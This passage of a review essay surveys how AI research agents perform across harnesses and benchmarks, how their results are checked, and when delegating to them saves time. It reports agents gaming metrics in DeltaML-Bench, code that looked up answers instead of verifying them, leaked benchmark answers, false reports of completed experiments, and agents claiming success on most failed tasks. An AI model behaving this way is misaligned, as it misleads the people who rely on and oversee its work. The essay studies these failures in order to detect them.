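The simplest remedy is to run the agent's code, show the agent any error message and let it try again. In ScienceAgentBench, this removed most crashes, but most of the programs that ran still gave wrong results.

A harness can also send an agent back to fix faults that raise no error message. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a pool of 665,000 examples for training a model that answers questions about images. In each round, the agent writes a program that selects 10,000 examples. The harness checks the selection's size and format and searches it for text from the test questions. If it finds a problem, it returns the selection to the agent. Otherwise, it trains the model, scores it on eight benchmarks and reports the scores. The agent cannot edit the training or scoring code.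 A search for test questions would have exposed the overlapping data in the arithmetic study.

Fewer than 10 of more than 500 rounds crashed for reasons other than outside incidents. After ten rounds, Claude Code's best selection scored 33.7 on average, compared with 31.9 for a random selection. Part of that gain is luck from counting only the best round, since the best of ten random selections scored 32.5. The remaining 1.2 points probably reflect better choices.

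The agents mostly made small adjustments, such as changing how many examples came from each source. Kang and colleagues tried to broaden the search with different instructions. Optional advice, such as a list of possible strategies, barely changed the scores. When the agent had to adapt a published method in every round, the share of rounds that tried a new type of strategy rose from 27% to 67%. This requirement also produced the best single selection, at 34.9, but the average rose only to 34.0. When the agent had to cite evidence for each change, its reasons improved but its average score fell to 32.9. The team ran only a few sessions under each set of instructions, so differences this small are uncertain.

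### Searching over many versions of a program

An agent that keeps repairing one program can get stuck with a poor approach. A search harness, like the AI Scientist-v2's, keeps several versions of the program and returns to an earlier one when a change fails.

Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney (2026) compared their own search harness with a standard one in *DeltaML-Bench*. Each of the 48 tasks gives the agent a machine-learning paper, its code and data, and a published score to beat. The projects are real and untidy, although the team dropped any whose training people could not start within about 20 minutes. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 attempted every task with each harness, in four runs of up to six hours and two of up to twelve.

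| Model and harness | Beat the published score (6 hours) | Beat the published score (12 hours) | Metric gaming (6 hours) | Metric gaming (12 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, standard | 9.4% | 15.6% | 10.9% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5, search | 33.9% | 49.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, standard | 24.5% | 22.9% | 33.3% | 47.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, search | 30.2% | 19.8% | 0% | 0% |

Search more than tripled GPT-5's success rate. It helped Claude Sonnet 4 a little in the shorter runs but not in the longer ones, where the agent stopped after an average of 0.8 hours. In every configuration, five of the 48 tasks accounted for more than half of the total gain.

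The difference in metric gaming is more surprising. To detect it, the team scanned the agents' code, looked for saved models and logs that would show real training, and had a language model examine the record of each run. This audit flagged up to almost half of a model's runs with the standard harness, but none of the 576 runs with search. A search that keeps whatever scores highest might be expected to keep versions that game the score too.

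Moukpe and colleagues did not remove the search harness's components one at a time, so it is unclear which of them made the difference. They also did not measure how often the audit misses gaming or raises a false alarm. Scores can also mislead without gaming. In Epoch AI's InnovationEval, for example, agents repeated almost identical training runs and kept the luckiest results.

### Getting an agent to keep going

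Agents often stop before they have finished. When an agent says it is done, a harness can start a new session with the same files and prompt the agent to check them against the original instructions and add whatever is missing. The *Into the Unknown* benchmark relaunched agents this way up to five times per paper but did not compare the results with runs without relaunching. The closest evidence on whether relaunching helps is from PaperBench, where removing the option to stop early nearly doubled o1's score but lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

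Starting again from scratch helps in a different way, by keeping the agent from building on its earlier mistakes. DeltaML-Bench allowed 24 hours per task, split into either four shorter runs or two longer ones. With the search harness, a larger share of GPT-5's longer runs succeeded, but the four shorter runs beat the published score at least once on 30 tasks, compared with 27 for the two longer runs. The time limits may not explain much of this, because on average the agent stopped well before reaching them, after 2.4 hours in the shorter runs and 3.4 hours in the longer ones.

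Neither approach makes an agent persist with a difficult question. The agent that worked on TabPFN, for example, gave up its search early and never resumed it. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) addresses this problem with Station, a system in which six agents choose their own research directions and read each other's findings. A supervisor agent makes each of the others commit to a direction for a minimum period. Every 50 rounds, the agents must stop and consider whether their work would interest human researchers.

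The team gave Station the questions behind three recent conference papers, withheld the findings and counted how many the agents rediscovered. Station recovered 62.7% of the findings on average. The AI Scientist-v2, using one of Station's models at a time and the same total experiment time, recovered between 14.4% and 20.6%. GPT-5.5 graded the reports, and its grades agreed closely with a blind assessment by experts.

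When Du and Chung removed both the supervisor and the periodic assessments on one of the three questions, recovery fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. That is still about three times the best rival score on that question (19.2%), so most of Station's advantage there must come from something else, perhaps from several agents exploring independently and sharing what they find.

### Checks written before the run

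Programmers sometimes write tests before the code so that the tests describe what the program should do instead of what it happens to do, and the same order matters in research. Claude Fable 5 built its completion check from a faulty launch script and wrongly reported that all its experiments were complete. A check built from the original plan would have found the four experiments that never started.

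Ordinary software tests do not cover everything that can go wrong in a study. A function that calculates accuracy correctly will pass its test even if the agent applies it to the wrong data. *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (Waks and Glocker, 2026) therefore proposes a "study contract" that a person approves before the experiments start. It specifies the question, the data, the methods to compare, the measures, the planned runs and the required outputs. A program later compares the contract with what the agent did. If the contract lists 24 runs and 20 succeed, the report must account for all 24. The contract also states which changes the agent may make without asking, so the agent can still adapt to early results.

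To see what reviewers miss without such a plan, Waks and Glocker wrote eight small study packages, each in a sound version and a version with one fault. They asked 18 language models to review each package separately. At least 16 noticed each fault that left a contradiction in the files, such as unequal computing budgets for two methods. Only two noticed that a study had never declared how it divided its data, and only one noticed a missing results file. A reviewer cannot tell that a file is missing without knowing that the plan required it.

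The contract-checking program caught all eight faults, but the team had told it which rule to apply to each. The trial is better evidence of what reviewers need to know than of how well the program would work on real studies. There is still very little evidence on whether writing tests first makes research agents' code more accurate.

### A second agent that runs the code

The largest test of agents as checkers is *A Society of AI Scientists*. Samuel Schmidgall, Rehaan Ahmad and 41 co-authors published it on November 19, 2026 (Torres, *No. 036*, 2026). According to Maier's detailed account, *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026), 35 laboratories ran 936 agents for twelve weeks. The agents shared a preprint server, wrote 936 studies and reviewed each other's work. People provided the hardware, budgets and topics but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Most experiments used fairly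 small language models, so that other agents could check the results by running code.

The agents also kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them. Some agents audited headline findings by recalculating them from these files, and they reproduced every finding they tested. This is good evidence that those numbers were real, but it doesn't show how often an audit would catch a wrong number. Recalculating a result from saved outputs also doesn't test whether repeating the experiment would give the same result.

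Reading the code exposed deeper problems. One laboratory founded a journal edited by an agent. When the referees were unavailable, the editor read the code of three submissions and found within 15 minutes that none of them supported its paper's claim. In one, the program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up instead. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

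Referees that read only the text did much worse. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the studies' data. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 (49%) overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 (20%) of the 120 minor ones. An author or editor could not have told which criticisms would overturn the conclusion without running the scripts.

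Agents misread results even when they had run the code. Of 552 abstracts that reported null results, 68% presented the lack of a significant effect as proof that there was none. In one case, agents plotted thousands of errors from an overloaded service as a "collapse" of self-improvement. The errors were real, and each was traceable to a log, but they were unrelated to the research question.

### How independent is the second agent?

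A reviewer is less useful if it shares the author's assumptions. About two thirds of the agents in the 936-agent study ran on Claude models, and Maier reports that agents built on the same model families had the same blind spots. Torres describes a protein-design competition in which Yue Shen's team gave separate agents the roles of coordinator, executor and reviewer. The reviewer helped, but it sometimes missed errors because it shared the other agents' assumptions.

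People can provide some of the independent checking that agents lack. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) used complete transcripts to trace who contributed to each decision in three experiments at a synchrotron, a source of intense X-rays. Between 59% and 68% of error corrections involved more than one participant, whether human or agent. This doesn't prove that an agent working alone would have missed those errors.

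Self-review is the least independent check, and in AutoResearchEval agents usually left their conclusions unchanged after finding a serious flaw. Agents did somewhat better in the 936-agent study, where 20 of the 62 agents in the first laboratory publicly corrected their own claims before publication, often within hours. The study's wider community gave negative results the same credit as positive ones, so agents had less reason to protect a positive finding than an agent with a score to beat. This may have made it easier to admit a mistake.

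The study also compared 202 of the agents' papers with similar papers by people. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reported that the agents' research was more rigorous but introduced far fewer new concepts. However, the agents' overall advantage in rigour came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. The judges were also language models that read only the text, a method that had performed badly elsewhere in the study.

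### Tying each number to its file

A provenance record links each number to the run and file that produced it. It addresses the misattributed values that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found in agents' papers. If nobody kept one during the work, a program can try to reconstruct it.

The obvious method is to search the agent's files for the reported value. This accepts 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers, because a misattributed value is by definition somewhere in the files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter checker that works in four steps:

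1. It extracts each decimal number, percentage or number in scientific notation from the paper, along with the surrounding words or table headings.
2. It finds the same value, allowing for rounding, in files that the experiments produced. It ignores the agent's notes and code, since a number there is no evidence that an experiment produced it.
3. It measures how well the words around the number match the label in the file.
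4. It repeats the search with ten slightly altered values, such as 0.4585 in place of 0.4583. The real number must match better than all of them.

The score in the third step is

s = |C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| · |C|),

where C is the set of words around the number in the paper and E is the set of words in the file's label and path. The score is high when the two sets share many words, and the checker requires at least 0.12. In one paper, an entropy of 0.8749 matched a value labelled "half_chain_entropy_bits" with a score of 0.38, so the checker certified it. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000. That value occurred 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the checker rejected it.

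In a sample labelled by people, 78 of the 85 numbers the checker certified (92%) came from the right source. However, it certifies only about a quarter of all numbers, and most of those it leaves out are also correct, so a missing certificate is a reason to look more closely rather than evidence of an error.

Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence, recognised 97% of the correctly sourced numbers in a test sample. But across all the labelled numbers, it accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted 7. They were right about 51 of the 52 numbers they both approved. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore suggest using the checker first, then a language model to sort the remaining numbers for human review.

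The benchmark's judge rated Claude Opus 5.5's papers almost as highly for integrity as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but the checker certified only 14% of Opus 5.5's numbers, compared with 63% of Sol's. One possible reason the judge missed this difference is that it examined only a few prominent numbers in each paper.

Even a perfect record of where results came from wouldn't show whether the experiment was sound. The agent that compared a simple forecasting model with a barely trained neural network did its arithmetic correctly, so its headline figure would pass a provenance check even though the comparison was worthless.

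### Better models or better harnesses?

DeltaML-Bench tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 with both a standard harness and a search harness. In the six-hour runs, switching to the search harness raised GPT-5's success rate by 24.5 percentage points and Claude's by 5.7. Claude was 15.1 points ahead with the standard harness, but GPT-5 was 3.7 points ahead with the search harness. The effect of either the model or the harness therefore depends on the other.

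On Station's open-ended questions, the choice of system affected scores far more than the choice of model. Changing the model inside the AI Scientist-v2 moved its average by about 6 points, while Station scored at least 42 points higher. In Kang and colleagues' tests, the two mattered about equally. Four agents with different models averaged between 32.8 and 33.7, and Claude Code under different instructions averaged between 32.9 and 34.0. *The Agentic Scientist* (Ha, 2026) describes a system that checks each stage of a study against a list of criteria, and reports that reliability depended on how the system coordinated its agents as well as on the underlying model.

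Newer models seem to help most with honest reporting. Alfaqeeh and colleagues report that on the *Into the Unknown* benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28% of the criteria on whether paper and code agreed, while the three other Anthropic models tested each failed at least 56%. GPT-6 Astra failed none. The agents did not all use the same harness, so the models may not explain all of the difference. Developers can also train a model on the results of running its ideas, but in Si and colleagues' experiments this training favoured safe ideas over better ones.

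Much of the evidence for harnesses comes from 2025 models and may not apply to newer ones. On CORE-Bench, switching the harness to Claude Code raised Claude Opus 4.5's score but lowered the older Opus 4.1's. A harness that compensates for one model's weaknesses can hinder another model, so developers need to test the model and harness they plan to use together.

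## What real scientific and engineering work can agents do?

Agents do best when they start from a working solution and can measure every change. In REE, a benchmark from November 2026, agents had up to 12 hours to improve a starter solution to each of 100 research problems. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the experts' solution on 86% of the problems, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so on 81%. The agents mostly adapted or combined known methods.

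### What the starter code and the score provide

A researcher starting a project has to choose a question, find data, install software and write a first version that runs. An agent given a working starter solution has most of this done already, so it avoids many of the problems with file formats, packages and mislabelled data that end other studies. If a change breaks the program, the agent can return to the last version that worked, so it loses one attempt rather than the whole study.

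With a score, the agent doesn't have to do the harder job of judging for itself whether a change was an improvement. Suppose each of an agent's ideas has a 2% chance of beating the expert solution. If the agent tests 50 independent ideas, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%. The agent can use a reliable score to find that idea and submit it, but otherwise it must work out which of the 50, if any, is good.

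*RSI-Forge* (2026) has a similar design, with 120 tasks built from research papers. A score of 0 means the agent did no better than the starting solution, and 1 means it reached the target. Each agent worked in three sessions and could read its earlier files and notes. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.754 after one session, 0.791 after two and 0.800 after three, so it made 94% of its progress in the first session. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 0.673 to 0.761. Agents given a good starting point seem to find most of the available improvement quickly and then slow down.

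The gains are smaller when the starting point is already strong. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), four agents tried to improve published machine-learning methods on 20 scientific benchmarks. All four raised the scores on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest mean gain, at 10.4%. Much of that came from three benchmarks, with gains of 64.4%, 46.4% and 14.7%. Its mean gain on the other 17 was about 4.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a slightly lower mean gain (9.6%) but was the best agent on nine benchmarks, compared with six for Opus.

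### Building parts of AI systems

Agents do well at some of the work that AI companies do themselves. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) compares 11 agents with software and models built by people, on six tasks in AI development. The proprietary agents averaged 1.01 times the human-built reference, and the open-weight agents averaged 0.53 times.

Claude Opus 5.5 beat the reference in several different kinds of work. In pre-training, where a model learns from a large body of text, the model it trained reached a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 12.77, compared with 14.17 for the OLMo 2 baseline. Its software for running models earned $11.52 per hour of GPU time, compared with $8.18 for SGLang, a widely used program. On another task, it scored 0.468 against 0.438 for Claude Code. GPT-6.1 Sol was almost as good as the references overall, with an average of 0.968, at about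 a fifth of Opus 5.5's cost.

In post-training, the further training that turns a pre-trained model into a useful one, the proprietary agents roughly matched the reference, but no agent beat it. InnovationEval also tests agents on post-training, and they fell well short of a recently published technique. The two results are compatible because an agent can match an established method without being able to invent a better one.

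*RSIGym* (2026) also tests post-training, but with an easier standard. Six agents each tried to improve an open base model, Qwen3.5-35B, on five benchmarks, and they succeeded in 29 of 30 cases. A base model has only been pre-trained, so it has a lot of room for improvement. Spending more did not reliably produce better results. Claude Opus 5 came first overall while spending less than Claude Opus 5.5, and in one comparison it scored lower when it spent about twice as much as before.

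### Problems with structure to exploit

Job-shop scheduling is a good example from outside AI. A factory has many jobs, each made up of operations that must run on particular machines in a particular order, and the aim is to finish everything as early as possible. Companies usually use general-purpose commercial solvers for this. *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances* (2026) tested whether a coding agent could write a better solver for a specific problem.

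Given the same budget, the agents' programs matched or beat two commercial solvers, CP Optimizer and Hexaly, on large scheduling problems with a structure that a general solver does not exploit. Working alone and without expert knowledge, the agents also improved the solution to a problem with 100,000 operations. The choice of problems may have favoured the agents, and the results may not carry over to other kinds of optimisation. Within those limits, the finding is easy to trust because a short program can check that a schedule breaks no rules and measure how long it takes.

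### Physics and biology

Claude Opus 5.5 did much worse when it had to carry out whole physics studies. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) has 56 research tasks in nine areas of physics. Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code had the highest pass rate of any configuration, but passed only 46 of 168 runs (27.4%).

Human experts read all 168 runs and labelled what went wrong. The main weakness was a lack of rigour, followed by a lack of expert intuition. Gaps in physics knowledge and mistakes in execution mattered less. One form of poor rigour was circular checking, where an agent might derive a formula, write a program based on it, and treat the program's agreement with the formula as proof that both are right. This check would pass even if the derivation contained an error.

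The 86% in REE and the 27% in physics are both for Opus 5.5, so the model can't explain the gap. The gap fits the experts' diagnosis, because a trustworthy score would replace the self-checking that the agent did badly. But the subjects and pass rules also differ, so the gap doesn't measure how much a starter solution and a score help.

In biology, agents have improved only slowly at repeating published analyses from raw data. In October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon had the top average score, 0.523 out of 1, on the leaderboard of Edison Scientific, a company that builds AI for science. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 0.480 in August. The agents are given instructions on method, so their low scores reflect trouble with long analyses more than a shortage of ideas.

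Progress has been much faster on a test of scientific work cited in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*. Among four models, all from 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 10%, GPT-5.6 Sol 22%, Claude Fable 5.1 53% and GPT-6 Astra 65%.

### Freelance projects

Paying customers rarely supply a scoring program, so commercial work is a useful check on benchmark results. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests agents on real freelance projects from many sectors. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the test's 240 projects came from 358 verified freelancers and are worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good.

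| Agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Best agent in October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 41.3% |

The figures from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5 come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the last two rows come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In 13 months, the best result rose from 6 of the 240 projects to about 99.

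The 41% completion rate reflects stronger harnesses as well as better models. The Center for AI Safety used both in its 2026 tests and did not separate their effects. The rate also counts every project equally, regardless of what it pays. If agents do better on small jobs, their share of the $144,000 could be much lower than 41%.

Most of these projects are not research, but they are useful evidence because a person compares the whole result, including its presentation, with professional work. By that standard, agents could complete almost none of the projects in 2025 and still fail on more than half of them.

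### Code that passes its tests and code that people would accept

Programmers have long been able to score code easily and automatically by running tests on it. In 2025, METR checked how well test results predict whether code is usable. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had originally taken people 1.3 hours on average.

The agent's code passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its solutions by hand and judged that none could be added to the project without substantial extra work. Four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and one still got the core function wrong.

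Four solutions are too few to estimate how often passing code is usable. Even if half of such solutions were mergeable, a sample of four would contain none about 6% of the time. Both projects also have unusually strict standards. But the review showed that an agent can get the main logic right and still leave a person with a lot of work.

FrontierCode, a benchmark by the coding company Cognition, addresses the same problem on a larger scale and with newer models. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, recruited more than 20 open-source maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. The maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task and wrote criteria for what they would merge. The criteria cover whether the code works, the quality of the tests, the style and whether the change stays within scope.

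Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) made the tasks larger and the criteria stricter. The agent receives an informal request and has to infer much of what the maintainer would want. For example, a user may report a bug in one part of the program when a similar part has the same bug, and a thorough developer would fix both.

Claude Opus 5.5 led in October with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%, down from 54.6% and 53.3% on the previous version. The stricter standard lowered weaker models' scores far more, with Kimi K3 falling from 44.2% to 17.7%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1%, according to Anthropic.

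It would be wrong to read 45.5% as the share of changes that maintainers would merge. A solution scores zero if it fails any blocking criterion, which is a fault that would make a maintainer stop the review. Otherwise it earns a weighted share of the points. The average score is therefore

score = (share that clear the blocking criteria) × (average score of those solutions).

Opus 5.5's result could mean that half its solutions cleared the blocking criteria and averaged 91%, or that 60% did so and averaged 76%. At least 45.5% of its solutions must have cleared the criteria, since no solution can score above 100%.

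The standard may also be higher than the one people meet. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project adopted, often because a closer review found subtle faults in the project's version. In one case, an agent auditing the tasks found a security flaw in the adopted code.

### Epoch AI's own jobs

For *How close is AI to taking my job?*, published in early 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over parts of his own job to AI, and it failed every task. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that looked acceptable at first, but it had so many problems of style and accuracy that Ho would have preferred to start again. He gave AI a 5% chance of managing this task by the end of 2026.

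*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a regular test of whether models can do Epoch's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Graders use the same criteria for models as for employees, and Epoch would consider a task safe to automate only if a model met all of them. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the criteria on average. Neither met all the criteria for any task, and Epoch would have rejected or revised all of their work if an employee had submitted it.

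One failure resembles those in the shadow evaluations. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their limit on output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. The code ran and the agent counted these failures correctly, but it reported them as a key finding about what the models could do rather than as a result of its own setup error.

The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement or picking up a style from examples. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even when given many examples of Epoch's graphics. But its basic charts were usually acceptable on the first try, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it.

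Three weeks later, Hong published results for six newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly equal on Epoch's general index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a bad sign for systems that rely on agents to judge when they have finished.

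### When does delegation save time?

An agent can be useful long before it meets an employer's full standard, as long as checking its work takes less time than it saves. Suppose a person would need H hours for a task, the agent succeeds with probability p, and checking its result takes C hours. If the agent fails, the person does the task from scratch. Suppose also that checking catches every error and that giving the instructions takes no time. The person then spends on average

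C + (1 − p) · H

hours. This is less than H when

C < p · H.

If a task takes a person 10 hours and an agent succeeds at it half the time, delegating saves time on average when checking the agent's work takes less than 5 hours. With 3 hours of checking, the person spends 8 hours on average instead of 10, because half the time they still have to do the task themselves. If the agent succeeded 90% of the time, delegating would save time even with 8 hours of checking, but at a 10% success rate checking would have to take less than an hour.

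A failed attempt may still be worth repairing. If the repair takes R hours, the condition becomes

C < H − (1 − p) · R.

METR estimated that the agent's solutions in its 2025 review would take 42 minutes to repair on average, while the tasks had taken people 78 minutes. So even with p = 0, delegation would have saved time if someone could give the instructions and understand the agent's code in less than 36 minutes. For solutions that had passed the tests, the average repair was 26 minutes. METR calls these estimates very rough. Its separate trial with experienced developers, which included the same two projects, found that AI tools slowed them down, so the possible saving did not appear in practice.

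An agent's average success rate can also hide large differences between tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds 95% of the time on one kind of 10-hour task and 5% of the time on another, and checking each result takes 3 hours. A person with one of each would need 20 hours to do both alone. If the agent tried both and the person redid any failures, the expected total would be 16 hours. Delegating only the task that suits the agent would reduce it to 13.5 hours. Knowing which tasks an agent can do can therefore save time, even if its overall success rate stays the same.

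Agents seem to complete some professional tasks consistently across repeated runs. The company Mercor (2026), which tests agents on professional work, found that GPT-6 Astra solved 56.3% of tasks in all four of its runs, the highest share of any model. On other tasks, a model might make sense of a confusing set of messages in one run but in another not even look for the information it needed.

### The cost of errors that nobody notices

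The calculation so far assumes perfect checking. Now suppose that checking misses a share q of the agent's failures, and that each missed failure later costs L hours. This includes finding the error, redoing the task and repairing any work that depended on it. The average total is

C + (1 − p) · (1 − q) · H + (1 − p) · q · L,

so delegation saves time when

C < p · H − (1 − p) · q · (L − H).

Suppose a missed failure wastes 40 hours on the same 10-hour task with p = 0.5. If checking misses one failure in five, the limit on checking time falls from 5 hours to 2. If it misses a third of failures, the limit is zero, so delegation can't save time however quick the check is.

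Someone who records only the hours spent on the task itself can easily overlook this loss, because they count missed failures as successes that needed no repeat work. With q = 0.2 and L left out, the limit appears to rise from 5 hours to 6, so the person seems to be saving more time even though one in six of the results they accept is wrong.

A longer check can therefore save time overall. In the same example, with a one-hour check that misses half of the failures, the average total is 13.5 hours, which is longer than doing the task alone. With a three-hour check that misses 5% of them, the average is 8.75 hours.

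An agent's own report is a poor substitute for checking its work. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* covers office tasks that involve several apps, and counts a task as complete only if everything in the apps ends up as it should. In one analysis, Claude Opus had reported success in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini in 91%. A person who accepted Opus's reports would miss 72% of its failures (q = 0.72). For the same 10-hour task and a success rate of one half, accepting the reports would save time only if a missed failure wasted less than about 24 hours.

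In research, an error missed at first may never be found. The main harm is a false conclusion that other people rely on, and hours are a poor measure of that harm.

The calculation helps explain why agents are so useful for problems with a reliable automatic check. A program can check a schedule in moments, so both C and q are close to zero. The same is true of formal mathematics, where a proof checker verifies each step and people mainly need to confirm that the theorem is stated correctly. But an expert may need almost as long to check a physics derivation as to produce it.

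### Are agents already automating AI research?

AI companies say they are trying to build automated AI researchers and that agents are speeding up their work. OpenAI has a system for well-defined research tasks. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same model with different safeguards. It reports that the model helped engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, designed three working electronic devices, solved two open problems in black hole physics and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

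These results are impressive, and some go beyond engineering. But a list of successes doesn't show how reliable agents are, because it leaves out the failed attempts. People also directed much of the work or used its results. The companies' accounts are therefore stronger evidence that agents make researchers faster than that agents can replace them.

The benchmarks support the claim that agents can speed up a large part of AI development. Agents can tune training methods, write efficient software for running models and raise a model's score on a fixed set of tests. Since AI companies do a lot of this work and can score it, they may gain more from agents than most other employers do.

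Owen and Bye accept that AI can do software engineering, create datasets and optimise a defined measure, but their objection concerns complete research projects. In InnovationEval, the agents gave detailed descriptions of methods that did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they had drawn on. Researchers had to check every result, so C in the calculation above is large.

METR was similarly cautious about GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's cheating made its time horizon impossible to measure well, so METR relied partly on other benchmark scores and the general trend in AI. It concluded that the model would not make fully automated AI research possible. That conclusion applies only to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI has since released more capable models.

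*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* replies to the sceptics that almost all the tests they cite used older models. Newer models can do much better, as the rise from 10% to 65% on one science test shows. But FrontierPhysics used Opus 5.5 and Epoch's November test included Fable 5.2, so the objection no longer applies to all the evidence. The sceptics still have the better case on whether agents can choose what to investigate, design an experiment that can answer the question and write a report that people can trust without checking.

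### Agents as assistants

Some developers think agents should work with scientists instead of replacing them. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a system with this aim. A scientist supplies the data and a research brief, and can also supply a collection of papers, which the system summarises without using outside sources. A director agent tests hypotheses with help from other agents that search the web or write longer reports on the literature, and passes findings between them.

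Scientists can help with things that agents do badly. A chemist may know that an instrument drifts after an hour, or that a label in an old file is wrong, and these facts may not be written down where an agent could find them. Scientists can also stop a project that is answering the wrong question, which the agents in the shadow evaluations did not do.

The best evidence for pairing agents with people who know the subject comes from work in which the agent's output is mostly good but seldom complete, such as Epoch's tasks and much of the code in FrontierCode. The person can keep the useful part and repair the rest. In a small trial by Nadgir and colleagues, people reproduced published results about twice as fast with an agent.

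Agents need less human involvement at each step when a program can judge the result. The scheduling agents improved a known solution without expert knowledge, and starting from a human idea did not help in Chen and colleagues' search for ways to reduce faults in small models. In such cases, a scientist's time is better spent making sure the score measures the right thing.

By Amdahl's law, supervision also limits how much research people can do. If a project needs 10 hours of a scientist's time and agents can take over all but 2 of them, the scientist can complete at most five times as many projects. However fast the agents are, that limit rises only if they need less direction and checking.
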